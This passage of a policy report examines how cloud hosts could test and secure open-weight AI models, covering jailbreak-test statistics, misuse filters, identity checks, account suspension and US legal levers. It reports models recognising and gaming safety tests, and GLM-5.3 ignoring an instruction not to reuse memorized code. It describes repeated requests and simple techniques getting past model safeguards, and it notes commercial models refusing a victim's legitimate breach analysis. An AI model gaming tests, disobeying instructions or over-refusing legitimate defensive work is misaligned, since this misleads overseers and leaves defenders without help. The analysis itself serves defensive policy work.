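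Testing a model only a few times gives an uncertain estimate of its success rate. UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 per cent.

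Requiring no failures in 300 trials would also reject many good models. A model with a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would pass only 22 per cent of the time. A larger test that allows a few failures would reject fewer good models. One failure in about 475 trials, or two in about 630, supports the same 1 per cent limit.

Hosts would also have to report every attempt. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time has roughly a one in 20 chance of passing the 300-trial test. If the host ran the test 20 times, the model would have a 63 per cent chance of passing at least once, and the host could publish only that result.

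The trials have to differ enough to count separately. A tester could make 300 trials by wording each of 30 requests ten ways, but a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse most of the others. Customers would learn little more from the 300 trials than from testing each request once.

### Attackers who keep trying

These calculations assume that future requests will resemble the ones in the test, but attackers change their approach until something works. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better because they learn from each refusal.

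Attackers share the jailbreaks they find. A model might resist 299 of 300 known jailbreaks, but once someone publishes the one that works, anyone can use it. If that jailbreak succeeds 90 per cent of the time, that is the model's failure rate against the people using it, even if its average failure rate in testing was low.

A good test measures how much effort it takes to break a model. CAISI's automated system does this by tracking the success rate of the best attack found so far as the number of attempts grows. A minimum standard could require a model to withstand a set number of tailored attempts, and hosts could publish how many it took to break the model. The required number would need updating, since the same number of attempts would become a harder test as attack tools improved.

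### Models that recognise tests or break the rules

Test results are also too optimistic if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that, within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. Testers can't assume that a model that recognises a test would behave the same way with a real customer, although recognising the test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

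Irregular found a related problem in GLM-5.3. It asked the model to find flaws that testers had added to open-source code. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, code the model had memorized in training contributed to the answer. Irregular hadn't forbidden this in those runs, but the use of memorized code made the model look better at discovering flaws than it may be.

In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A tester who checked only the answers would have recorded a success. An agent that ignores a rule in a test might also ignore a customer's instruction to leave certain files alone.

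Irregular recommends monitoring a model's reasoning and actions as well as its answers. A host can do this with an open-weight model whose reasoning it can see. The host can also use unpublished test questions and scenarios that look like customers' ordinary work. The model may still recognise the test despite these measures, which is one reason to keep monitoring it after launch.

### Absolute limits and comparisons with other models

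DeepSeek's agents were found to be 12 times as likely as other models to follow malicious instructions, but a business can't tell from that ratio alone how often it would have a problem. Hypothetical rates of 6 per cent and 0.5 per cent would give the same ratio as 60 per cent and 5 per cent.

Remler argues in *Red Lines* for judging Chinese models in absolute terms, because he thinks rankings breed complacency when America's lead grows and defeatism when it narrows. He mainly discusses what the models can do, but his argument also applies to security. If the leading American models are easy to hijack, a customer gains little from knowing that a Chinese model is equally easy to hijack.

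An absolute limit can also reflect how the customer will use the model. If an agent reads 10,000 emails a day, ten of which contain a hidden attack, and 1 per cent of attacks succeed, attackers will hijack the agent about once every ten days. That might be tolerable for an agent that only labels emails, but not for one that pays invoices.

An absolute score depends on the details of the test. In its July report, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building software attacks. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month scored GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent on the same benchmark, presumably because the testers had set it up differently. If a security test varied this much, a model close to the limit could pass in one laboratory and fail in another.

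If a tester runs the same reference model every time and its score suddenly changes, the test has probably changed. The score of the best American model would make a poor pass mark because it keeps rising, so a hosted model could pass in January and fail in June without changing. The standard could instead set absolute limits and use a fixed reference model to keep the tests consistent.

### Testing with and without filters

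CAISI's July comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models partly measured the filters that American developers put around their models. CAISI left those filters on for the jailbreak and hijacking tests. It tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without adding any, because a customer who installed one of those models would get it without filters. For the tests of hacking ability, CAISI turned the American filters off to find out how much the models could do.

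CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own cloud servers. It warns that versions hosted by other companies could give different results when tested, especially for security. This approach makes sense for someone who plans to install the model on rented processors, but it may be unfair to a host that adds good filters. CAISI's figures are therefore a poor substitute for testing the service that a customer will buy.

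Hosts need test results for the model both with and without filters. Testing the bare model shows how it behaves when filters fail, and all hosts with identical weights can share the result. This test should cover the form of the model that hosts run. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version, and it checked that compression hadn't noticeably reduced the model's performance.

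Each host would then test its own service with the default filters. It should also test the weakest settings a customer can choose, since Microsoft lets customers turn off its text filter. The host could still sell a model that passes only with the filter on, but would have to say so clearly or prevent customers from turning the filter off.

Filters are less reliable against hijacking than against openly harmful requests. A filter can recognise a request for malware, but an instruction such as "forward this invoice to our accountant" looks the same whether the user or an attacker wrote it. A model that does well on a jailbreak test with its filters turned on therefore still needs a hijacking test.

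### Does ideological bias belong in a security standard?

A tester measures this kind of bias by asking about subjects such as Taiwan or the Tiananmen Square massacre and checking the answers against a list of false or misleading official claims. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. A low score means only that the model rarely repeated the claims on the list, and the score may differ between languages.

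In Just Security, Remler argues that these answers are a security problem because businesses are building the models into search engines and consumer products, where Beijing's account of history could become the default. He adds that the bias extends to topics beyond China. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states. Chinese rules require models to reflect "socialist core values", so the bias is at least partly deliberate. A host that sells such a model without a warning may be spreading propaganda without knowing it.

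Remler writes that CAISI has found that this alignment increases with every new Chinese model. This claim is hard to check for the newest models because CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no results for bias.

Political bias arguably doesn't belong in a security standard, because a model's opinion of Taiwan doesn't help a thief steal a customer's data, and a company that uses the model to sort invoices may never see a political answer. An official list of wrong answers would also give the government some power over political speech. An administration could add claims made by its domestic opponents, and American developers would then have a commercial reason to train their models to agree with the administration.

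These objections support not letting bias decide whether a model passes, but they are weaker arguments against publishing the bias results, especially for factual questions. For example, soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and a company that makes a homework assistant would want to know if a model denies it. An independent body could choose the questions and include false claims by several governments, including the American government.

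CrowdStrike's comparison of code written with and without political details in the request belongs in the code test, where a model could fail because of the result. If those details make a model write weaker code, the customer has a security problem, whatever anyone thinks of the model's politics.

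## Limiting misuse of dangerous capabilities once a model is running

A host may have good reasons to sell a model even if testing shows it can help with cyberattacks, since security teams want the same abilities. The host then has to control who uses the model and what they get from it. These controls matter more than they did a year ago because open-weight models have become much better at hacking.

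### What open-weight models can do for an attacker

Shortly before Moonshot published K3's weights, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models with earlier closed ones on 70 hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On longer attacks against simulated company networks, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

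The simulated networks had no defenders watching them, so these results probably overstate what the models could do to a well-run company. But CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2, which newer models soon overtook. In July, CAISI reported that Kimi K3 had scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, the test of building software attacks, outperforming GLM-5.2.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In September, CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking.

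Later that month, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which is almost certainly the report that the House committees cite without naming the developer. According to the analysis, GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks on software without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

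Anthropic sells a competing product, so its view of GLM-5.3, a cheaper rival, deserves some caution. CAISI's assessment supports Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities, and Irregular's tests support those about its weak safeguards. The comparison with Claude is less useful to a host, because Anthropic's safeguards include filters around the model, and a host could put filters around GLM-5.3 too.

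There is much less evidence about biological and chemical weapons than about hacking. CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer biology questions, not whether its answers were correct. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. A host therefore has a well-documented reason to control hacking, while its case for controlling weapons advice depends more on how bad the harm could be.

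### Why the host has to supply the safeguards

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove the safeguards built into them. The developer of a closed model can also monitor requests and ban users, but UK AISI points out that these measures only work for someone who controls access to the model. Once the weights are public, the developer no longer has that control over copies that others run.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to a news report by Baptista and Chen. A host that downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but would probably have to build its own screening and monitoring. If the host lets customers import altered copies of the model, they may be able to train the refusals away.

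The host is therefore the only company that can both see what its customers ask an open-weight model and block the answers. How much it can see and block depends on how it delivers the model.

| Control | Managed access | Catalogue deployment | Rented processors | Repository | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Yes | Yes, by the catalogue's owner | Yes | For downloaders, but they can pass copies on | Yes |
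| Access tiers | Yes | Yes | No, because the customer installs the model | Only for the download | Yes, but customers can go directly to the host |
| Filters | Yes | Yes, by either company | No | No | Yes |
| Detection across accounts | Yes | Yes, if the two companies share records | Only from payments and network traffic | Only from downloads | Yes, for its own customers |
| Suspension | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the customer keeps the weights | Only of future downloads | Yes |
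| Reports to authorities | Who asked and what they asked | The same, if the companies share records | Who rented the machine | Who downloaded the file | Who asked and what they asked |

### Checking who the customer is

A host can check a customer's identity before the customer sends any requests. If the customer is a business, the host might verify the business's registration, its payment method and the person opening the account. The check doesn't require the host to read requests, so it can be used even when a contract bars the host from inspecting them. However, it ends anonymous use, which could matter to a journalist investigating a government, and it leaves the host holding identity documents that someone might steal.

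Identity checks also fail when an attacker uses another customer's account, because the host attributes the requests to the customer it verified. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, the attacking models collected cloud credentials and used them to move further into the company's systems, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hosts should at least require a physical security key at login for their most dangerous models.

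In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American providers of cloud infrastructure and their foreign resellers to find out which customers were foreign and verify their identities. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

The proposal relied on two executive orders. President Trump's January 2021 order covered customer identification, and President Biden's October 2023 order added the reports on AI training. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for requiring those reports. The 2021 order remains in effect, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

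Even if finalized, the rule would have been a poor fit for hosted models. The draft covered services on which customers can run software of their choice, which includes rented processors but probably not services where customers only send requests to a model. Amazon sells both, so it would have had to check its customers anyway, but a company selling only access to models might not have had to. The AI reports also concerned training, so a foreign customer who rented processors just to run GLM-5.3 would not have triggered one.

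### Access tiers for vetted users

A host can offer everyone a model with restricted hacking abilities, and lift the restrictions for customers who show they need them. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic first released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

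Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 for two weeks, then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them. The delay gave those partners a short head start but did not control who used the model afterwards. A host could keep a permanent access tier for vetted users on its own service.

A host vetting a penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, might ask for proof of employment and a list of the systems the tester may attack. This can be more intrusive than an ordinary identity check because the list shows where a company thinks it is weak. The host should keep the list away from its sales staff and delete it when the work ends.

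Tiers tend to favour large organisations. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued for making advanced defensive tools available to open-source developers and small security teams as well. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer to vouch for them. The host could accept other evidence, such as years of public work on the program, and limit the volunteer's use of the tools to that program's code.

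A host also has less power to restrict an open-weight model than a closed one, because a rejected applicant can download the open-weight model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, which would take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each, about a fifth of K3's download. A criminal group could afford to rent machines to run a model of that size, though a casual attacker might give up.

### Filters on requests and answers

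An input filter checks each request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the customer. Both are usually smaller AI models trained to recognise dangerous material. The output filter can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request, but it has to hold back at least part of the answer while checking it, which slows the service.

A misuse filter has to process every request, but a host that promises not to store requests can still filter them in memory and delete them immediately. A promise not to inspect requests at all is harder to reconcile with filtering. The host could run the filter inside the customer's isolated environment and receive only a count of blocked requests. This would stop some misuse, but the host could not investigate who was responsible.

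Misuse is hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. A company testing its own defences and a thief may both want a working attack on a known flaw. A filter that checks only the request will get some of these cases wrong, and at the scale of a cloud service even a small error rate produces many mistakes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a host handles 10 million requests a day and that 100 of them are malicious. Its filter catches 90 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. The general formula is:

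share of flags that are correct = m × d / (m × d + (1 − m) × f)

Here m is the share of requests that are malicious, d is the share of malicious requests that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and works eight hours a day, the host needs about 105 reviewers.

| Filter | Malicious requests flagged, of 100 | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Reviewers needed |
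|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 105 |
| Less sensitive, with 0.01% false alarms | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 11 |
| Original, then a slower second filter | 81 | 200 | 29% | 3 |

The second filter in the last row keeps 90 per cent of the correct flags and 2 per cent of the false ones. It can be slower and more expensive because it processes only about 10,000 requests. Real filters may do worse, since a harmless request that one filter flags by mistake is likely to be flagged by the other too.

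The host could also skip human review and block every flagged request automatically. That would save the cost of the reviewers but interrupt about 10,000 harmless requests a day, affecting some customers much more than others. If security teams sent 1 per cent of all requests, and the original filter wrongly flagged 5 per cent of theirs but only 0.05 per cent of everyone else's, they would receive about 5,000 of the false alarms, roughly half the total. A host that vetted those teams and relaxed the filter for them could avoid many false alarms without helping an ordinary attacker.

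### Patterns across requests and accounts

An attacker can divide a job into steps that each look harmless. They might use one account to ask how a company's login system works, another to request a program that tries many passwords, and a third to ask how to compress a large database. To notice the connection, the host has to compare requests over time and link accounts that share a payment card or network address.

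A host could spot some possible misuse by counting how often each account resubmits requests the model has refused. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a hacking task, UK AISI's testers got past the refusal by repeating the request a few times. Spending is a worse signal, because an attacker could easily spend less than a small company. At advertised prices, one attempt at UK AISI's 32-step network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

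AI can do much of the searching. Hugging Face discovered the July break-in by using a language model to sort through its security alerts. It then used AI agents to reconstruct the attacker's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hosts could apply the same methods to their records of model use.

This control conflicts most directly with customers' privacy, because the host has to keep records to compare. It could store the filter's results, request times and account details, and delete the text. The host could then spot an account with 50 flagged requests in a week, but couldn't check whether the flags were right. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the text of flagged requests for a limited period and delete all other text immediately. Customers with zero-retention contracts would have to agree to this exception or lose access to the models that are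 best at hacking.

Detection is harder when more than one company handles a request. A host behind a router may receive thousands of people's requests through what looks like a single account. The router knows which customer sent each request, but it may not look for misuse. A standard could require routers to assign each customer a fixed code that doesn't reveal their name and attach it to each of their requests. The host could then tell the router which code to investigate.

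### Suspending accounts

It makes sense for a host to respond to suspected misuse in stages, first blocking a single request, then restricting the account to less capable models, and suspending it only after a person has looked at the evidence. Suspending an account too readily could shut down a hospital's appointment system because one employee asked a strange question, but waiting for proof may let an attack finish. An attack in progress would justify suspending the account immediately and reviewing the decision afterwards.

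Misuse may come from an attacker who has stolen a customer's password or hijacked its agent. In that case, the host should cut off the stolen login and phone the customer, since the attacker may be reading its email. Customers also need a quick way to appeal a suspension, with a named person who can restore service the same day.

A host that provides managed access can suspend a customer based on the requests themselves. A company that rents out processors usually has to rely on outside complaints or on signs such as a machine scanning thousands of other computers. Ending the rental stops the attack from that machine, but the customer may already have a copy of the model elsewhere. A suspended customer can also apply again under a new name, which is another reason to check identities at the start.

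### Reporting to the authorities

Hugging Face was the victim of the July break-in that it reported to law enforcement. A host would more often be reporting its own customer, which raises legal and commercial questions. The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that carry or store the public's communications from volunteering their contents to the government, but it makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. It is uncertain whether the act covers requests to a model. If it does, a host could report a plan to release a nerve agent but might need a court order before handing over a suspected data thief's records.

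Requiring hosts to report every flag would not help investigators. The original filter in the example above would send them about 10,000 mistaken reports a day, many about security researchers. A standard could limit reports to cases where a person at the host has found evidence of a real target or a serious attempt to make a weapon. The host could also warn the target, who can often act faster than the police. For example, telling a company that someone is attacking its payroll server is useful even without the customer's name.

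### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's experience in July is the best evidence that misuse controls can hurt defenders. To analyse the break-in, its staff had to give a model large amounts of real attack code and commands. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and quoted Hugging Face's later account that they "refused a large part of that work". Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* reports that the safeguards blocked the analysis entirely.

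The staff ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines instead, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in it inside the company. The OpenAI models behind the attack were running with reduced safeguards as part of an internal test, so the attacker was not bound by the kind of provider rules that the victim had to work within.

GLM-5.2 was probably useful because, as CAISI's hacking tests suggest, it mostly refuses only when someone states a malicious purpose. This makes it a good tool for honest investigators, but also for criminals who don't reveal their purpose. Tests by two other companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, suggest that GLM-5.2 is competitive at some defensive tasks, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026).

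Nvidia and 36 other companies, including Microsoft, have since formed an alliance to share open models and defensive tools. The companies want defenders to have AI they can inspect and run themselves. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this, since running a model requires processors, but the incident at Hugging Face supports its argument.

A hosting standard would not have stopped Hugging Face from using its own machines, but it could have stopped a smaller company that had no suitable hardware and was using GLM-5.2 through a cloud provider. If the standard required every host to filter GLM-5.2 as strictly as Anthropic filters Claude, that company would have had no quick alternative. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

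Hosts could avoid some of these refusals by relying more on output filters. An investigator's request is full of attack code, so an input filter is likely to block it. The answer is usually a timeline or a list of stolen passwords to change, which an output filter could let through. Output filters would help less when the defender needs working attack code, for example to check whether a repair has fixed a flaw.

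Vetted access suits those tasks better, provided the defender has it before the attack. Few companies would apply in advance for approval to analyse an attack they don't expect. A host could instead approve its business customers' security staff when the customers open an account, and leave the extra access switched off. During an incident, two named employees could switch it on for 72 hours with a physical key, which an attacker who had stolen only a password would not have. The host would check afterwards how the employees had used the access.

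Some defenders would still refuse to send stolen credentials to another company's service. The host could offer them a separate copy of the model on isolated machines, with records that only they can read. For those 72 hours, the host would know who was using the model but not what they asked. It could reasonably take that risk with a customer it had already vetted.

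## Who could set the standard and make it binding

NIST could write a standard for hosted models, but it can't make Amazon or Microsoft follow it. Officials with power over hosts would mostly be using laws Congress wrote for other purposes, such as controlling exports. At the start of December 2026, no federal rule set minimum security requirements for the models in American cloud catalogues.

### NIST guidelines and how they become compulsory

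NIST's founding statute already allows it to issue testing guidelines, so it could start without waiting for Congress. Remler writes in Just Security that NIST still needs a clear directive from the secretary of commerce and more money for regular testing. He estimates that CAISI could run a robust programme, including regular evaluations of Chinese models, for $60 million a year, though he doesn't break the figure down.

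Money alone wouldn't guarantee timely results. Remler, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department when DeepSeek-R1 came out, recalls that CAISI tested the model within a week, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. A host that relied on CAISI's tests would have had to delay the model for months or list it without the results.

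Private companies can ignore NIST's guidelines, but contracts can make them binding, as happened with SP 800-171. NIST published it in June 2015 for organisations outside the government that hold sensitive but unclassified federal information, such as drawings of an aircraft part. Two months later the Defense Department began writing it into contracts, and later gave suppliers until the end of 2017 to comply. After that, a supplier that ignored the guidance was breaking its contract, and one that lied about complying risked a fraud suit. Suppliers also had to impose the same terms on subcontractors that handled the information.

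Enforcement took much longer. For years the department mostly accepted suppliers' own word that they complied. It began phasing in a certification scheme in November 2025, more than ten years after NIST published the guidance.

The defence contract clause also affects cloud companies indirectly, because a supplier that stores this information in a commercial cloud must use a provider that meets requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate level. A similar clause could require suppliers to use only hosted models that meet NIST's guidelines. This would give the Defense Department influence over Fireworks, for instance, even if the two had no contract.

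Remler expects model standards to follow the same kind of path as SP 800-171, with cloud providers and business customers adopting them first and federal procurement following. But the Defense Department acted on SP 800-171 almost immediately, and its contracts gave many suppliers their main reason to comply. If contracts are again the main reason to comply, a NIST guideline without an early contract clause might not have much effect.

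### Federal procurement

Federal agencies can refuse to buy from a host that doesn't meet a standard. The legal basis is strong because the government is choosing its own suppliers rather than regulating everyone else. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell to federal agencies, so a contract clause would cover the largest hosts.

However, the clause might not change what those hosts offer to other customers. Amazon and Microsoft already run separate government clouds. Either could put a dozen tested models in its government catalogue and leave its commercial catalogue unchanged. A small host with no federal business could ignore the clause.

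The House committees' November recommendations also rely heavily on the government's spending power. They would prohibit Chinese models in government systems and federal contract work, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them, according to Yeni Şafak. The committees also want the government to remove these models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, which could require a separate power over private operators. Smalley reports that they want systematic evaluations of Chinese models. But the restrictions depend on a model's origin, so they would exclude a Chinese model even if it passed every test and would not apply to untested American models.

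The effect on hosts would depend on what "federal contract work" means. A narrow ban would stop a contractor from using Kimi K3 on an army project. A wider ban could follow the 2018 law on Huawei equipment, which bars agencies from contracting with companies that use the equipment, even for unrelated work. If selling access to a model counted as using it, Microsoft might have to choose between its federal contracts and offering Kimi K3 to anyone.

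Procurement decisions can also be arbitrary. On 27 February 2026, a presidential directive ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court blocked parts of the action a month later, as the National Law Review reports. A contract clause with published tests would take longer to write than a directive, but a host would know what it had to do to keep its customers.

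### The ICTS programme and its two precedents

The Commerce Department's ICTS programme lets it restrict technology transactions linked to foreign adversaries. It rests on a 2019 executive order issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the president broad economic powers in a declared emergency. Unlike procurement, the programme can bind a private host that never sells to the government. Remler would use this power to stop American firms from routing traffic to Chinese services, and argues that it could also bar them from hosting Chinese models.

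The Kaspersky decision of June 2024 applied to one company. It barred new sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software from July and updates from the end of September, and it stopped other companies from reselling the software or building it into their products. The decision came about three years after the Justice Department referred the case in 2021. Kaspersky had offered to let an outside organisation verify its products, but the Commerce Department prohibited them anyway because the company was still subject to Russian law.

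A similar order against Moonshot would name the company and its affiliates. It would prohibit American hosts from signing new agreements with Moonshot, offering its models or obtaining new versions, and might give them about 100 days to move existing customers to alternatives. If it also covered products that contain Moonshot's models, Anysphere would have to replace the Kimi base in its Composer models. Zhipu and DeepSeek would be unaffected until the department made a case against each. Remler suggests choosing which developers to restrict by their ties to Chinese security services, so Moonshot couldn't avoid the order by scoring well on a jailbreak test.

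The connected vehicles rule of January 2025 covers a type of technology rather than a named company. It prohibits certain software and hardware that connect cars to outside networks, as well as automated driving software, when the supplier is under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction or control. The department asked for public comments in March 2024 and finished the rule ten months later, but the software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. Manufacturers must declare that their vehicles comply, and they can apply for authorisation to make an otherwise prohibited transaction.

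A similar rule for hosted models might cover language models that customers can connect to tools. Hosts would need authorisation to offer any such model from a developer under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. They would also have to declare the origin of each covered model and of any model it was built on. Remler would use test results to decide which models, developers and uses the rule restricted. The department could also make passing NIST's tests a condition of authorisation, which would give those tests legal force.

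Drafters of a rule on hosted models couldn't copy the vehicle rule's definitions unchanged, because that rule exempts most open-source software. Moonshot could argue that the exemption should cover a model whose weights anyone can download. The department could reply that publishing weights isn't the same as publishing source code, because users can't see how the developer produced the weights. Unless the new rule settles this explicitly, its most important targets might be exempt.

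The ICTS programme covers only cases with a connection to a foreign adversary, so it can't set requirements for an American company's model without one. It could therefore enforce only part of the universal standard that Remler now favours.

### Legal objections to restricting published models

A host or developer could challenge an ICTS restriction using IEEPA itself. Congress barred presidents from using the act to regulate or prohibit imports of "information or informational materials", in any format. Federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A model's weights are a published file, so Moonshot or an American host could argue that they are informational material too. The government could answer that a model is a working tool, closer to antivirus software than to a film. It is uncertain which argument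 a court would accept.

A binding standard also faces a free speech objection. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights are a harder case because nobody can read an idea directly from trillions of them. But users receive text from a model, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. A rule that restricted models because of the views on Taiwan in their output would therefore be especially vulnerable.

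The government could cite the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. The court relied mainly on the danger of China collecting Americans' data. That reasoning applies fairly well to Moonshot's own service but much less well to a copy of Kimi K3 on Amazon's servers.

*Regulate, Don't Ban*, an essay in Just Security, says that using national security powers against Moonshot for allegedly distilling American models is "a clear abuse of these laws." It says victims of intellectual property theft should go to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing products from the American market. Moonshot has denied distilling its K3 model from other models. The essay's objection is reasonable for commercial disputes, but it doesn't apply to a restriction based on evidence of a backdoor.

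A hosting standard would probably be easier to defend in court than a ban on downloads, because it would regulate how a company provides a service and still let anyone obtain and study the weights. Requirements for repositories would carry more legal risk, because repositories mainly distribute published files.

### Export controls and the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and technology that leave the United States or go to foreigners. These controls are poorly suited to an American company using a Chinese model, which is closer to an import. They are better suited to foreigners using American models, and the government used them this way in June 2026.

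The department's letter of 12 June required licences for foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 came back on 1 July with additional safeguards, but in mid-July Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions.

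The suspension was fast. The first letter arrived days after the models' release, and the department didn't have to propose a rule or invite comments. The suspension also led Anthropic to add safeguards to Fable 5, which is the kind of result a security standard should achieve. OpenAI reportedly accepted government approval rights over some of its customers, according to the National Law Review.

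But American businesses lost access to two models that the letter had not forbidden them to use. Better identity checks might have allowed a narrower suspension, though confirming that a customer is an American company doesn't establish each employee's nationality. The department put nothing in the Federal Register, so other developers had no published criteria to follow. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that the power to "turn off the switch" would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that relied on them. A foreign business that wanted to avoid another suspension would have had good reason to try an open-weight Chinese model.

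The legal basis is also uncertain. Under managed access, the customer receives text while the weights stay with the host, which isn't clearly an export of the model. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier Commerce Department advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider sends the user no "commodity, software, or technology". Supplying a model's answers differs somewhat from supplying computing capacity, but a company challenging a similar letter could make a related argument.

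Export controls are weaker still for published weights. The January 2025 control on advanced models excluded them, according to Mondaq. It did cover the weights of closed models, even those trained abroad on machines subject to American export rules. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the department removed both provisions in November 2026. Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

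### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Computing power is one such chokepoint. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips through data centres abroad. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, describes the subject as remote access to "chips and servers", so this is not a rule on hosted models, though both involve cloud companies.

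The rule generally requires a licence when a supplier knows its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies based in China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed and precision, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 processors. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* describes guidance that gives data centres already above the limit until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission.

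The rule could target Moonshot if the company rented thousands of processors in Malaysia to train Kimi K3's successor, but it isn't aimed at an American company that sends requests to K3 on Bedrock. The rule also covers remote computing used to train or supply models for companies in the restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A foreign data centre that ran any model for a large Chinese customer might therefore need a licence, but it wouldn't have to test the model for jailbreaks or backdoors.

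The rule could still affect what American hosts can offer. Lin cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was behind schedule in November, and one source said the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. Such delays would leave hosts with fewer new Chinese models to test but would not make the existing ones safer.

The Commerce Department may also have exceeded its powers. WilmerHale notes that the bureau previously supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority to regulate remote access. If a court agreed that it needed this authority, the department would have even less basis for using export law to set general requirements for hosted models.

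### Bills in Congress

Congress could require every host that serves Americans to meet the same standard, whoever developed the model. It could also fund the testing and set penalties. None of the main AI bills before Congress in 2026 does quite this, because they mostly regulate developers.

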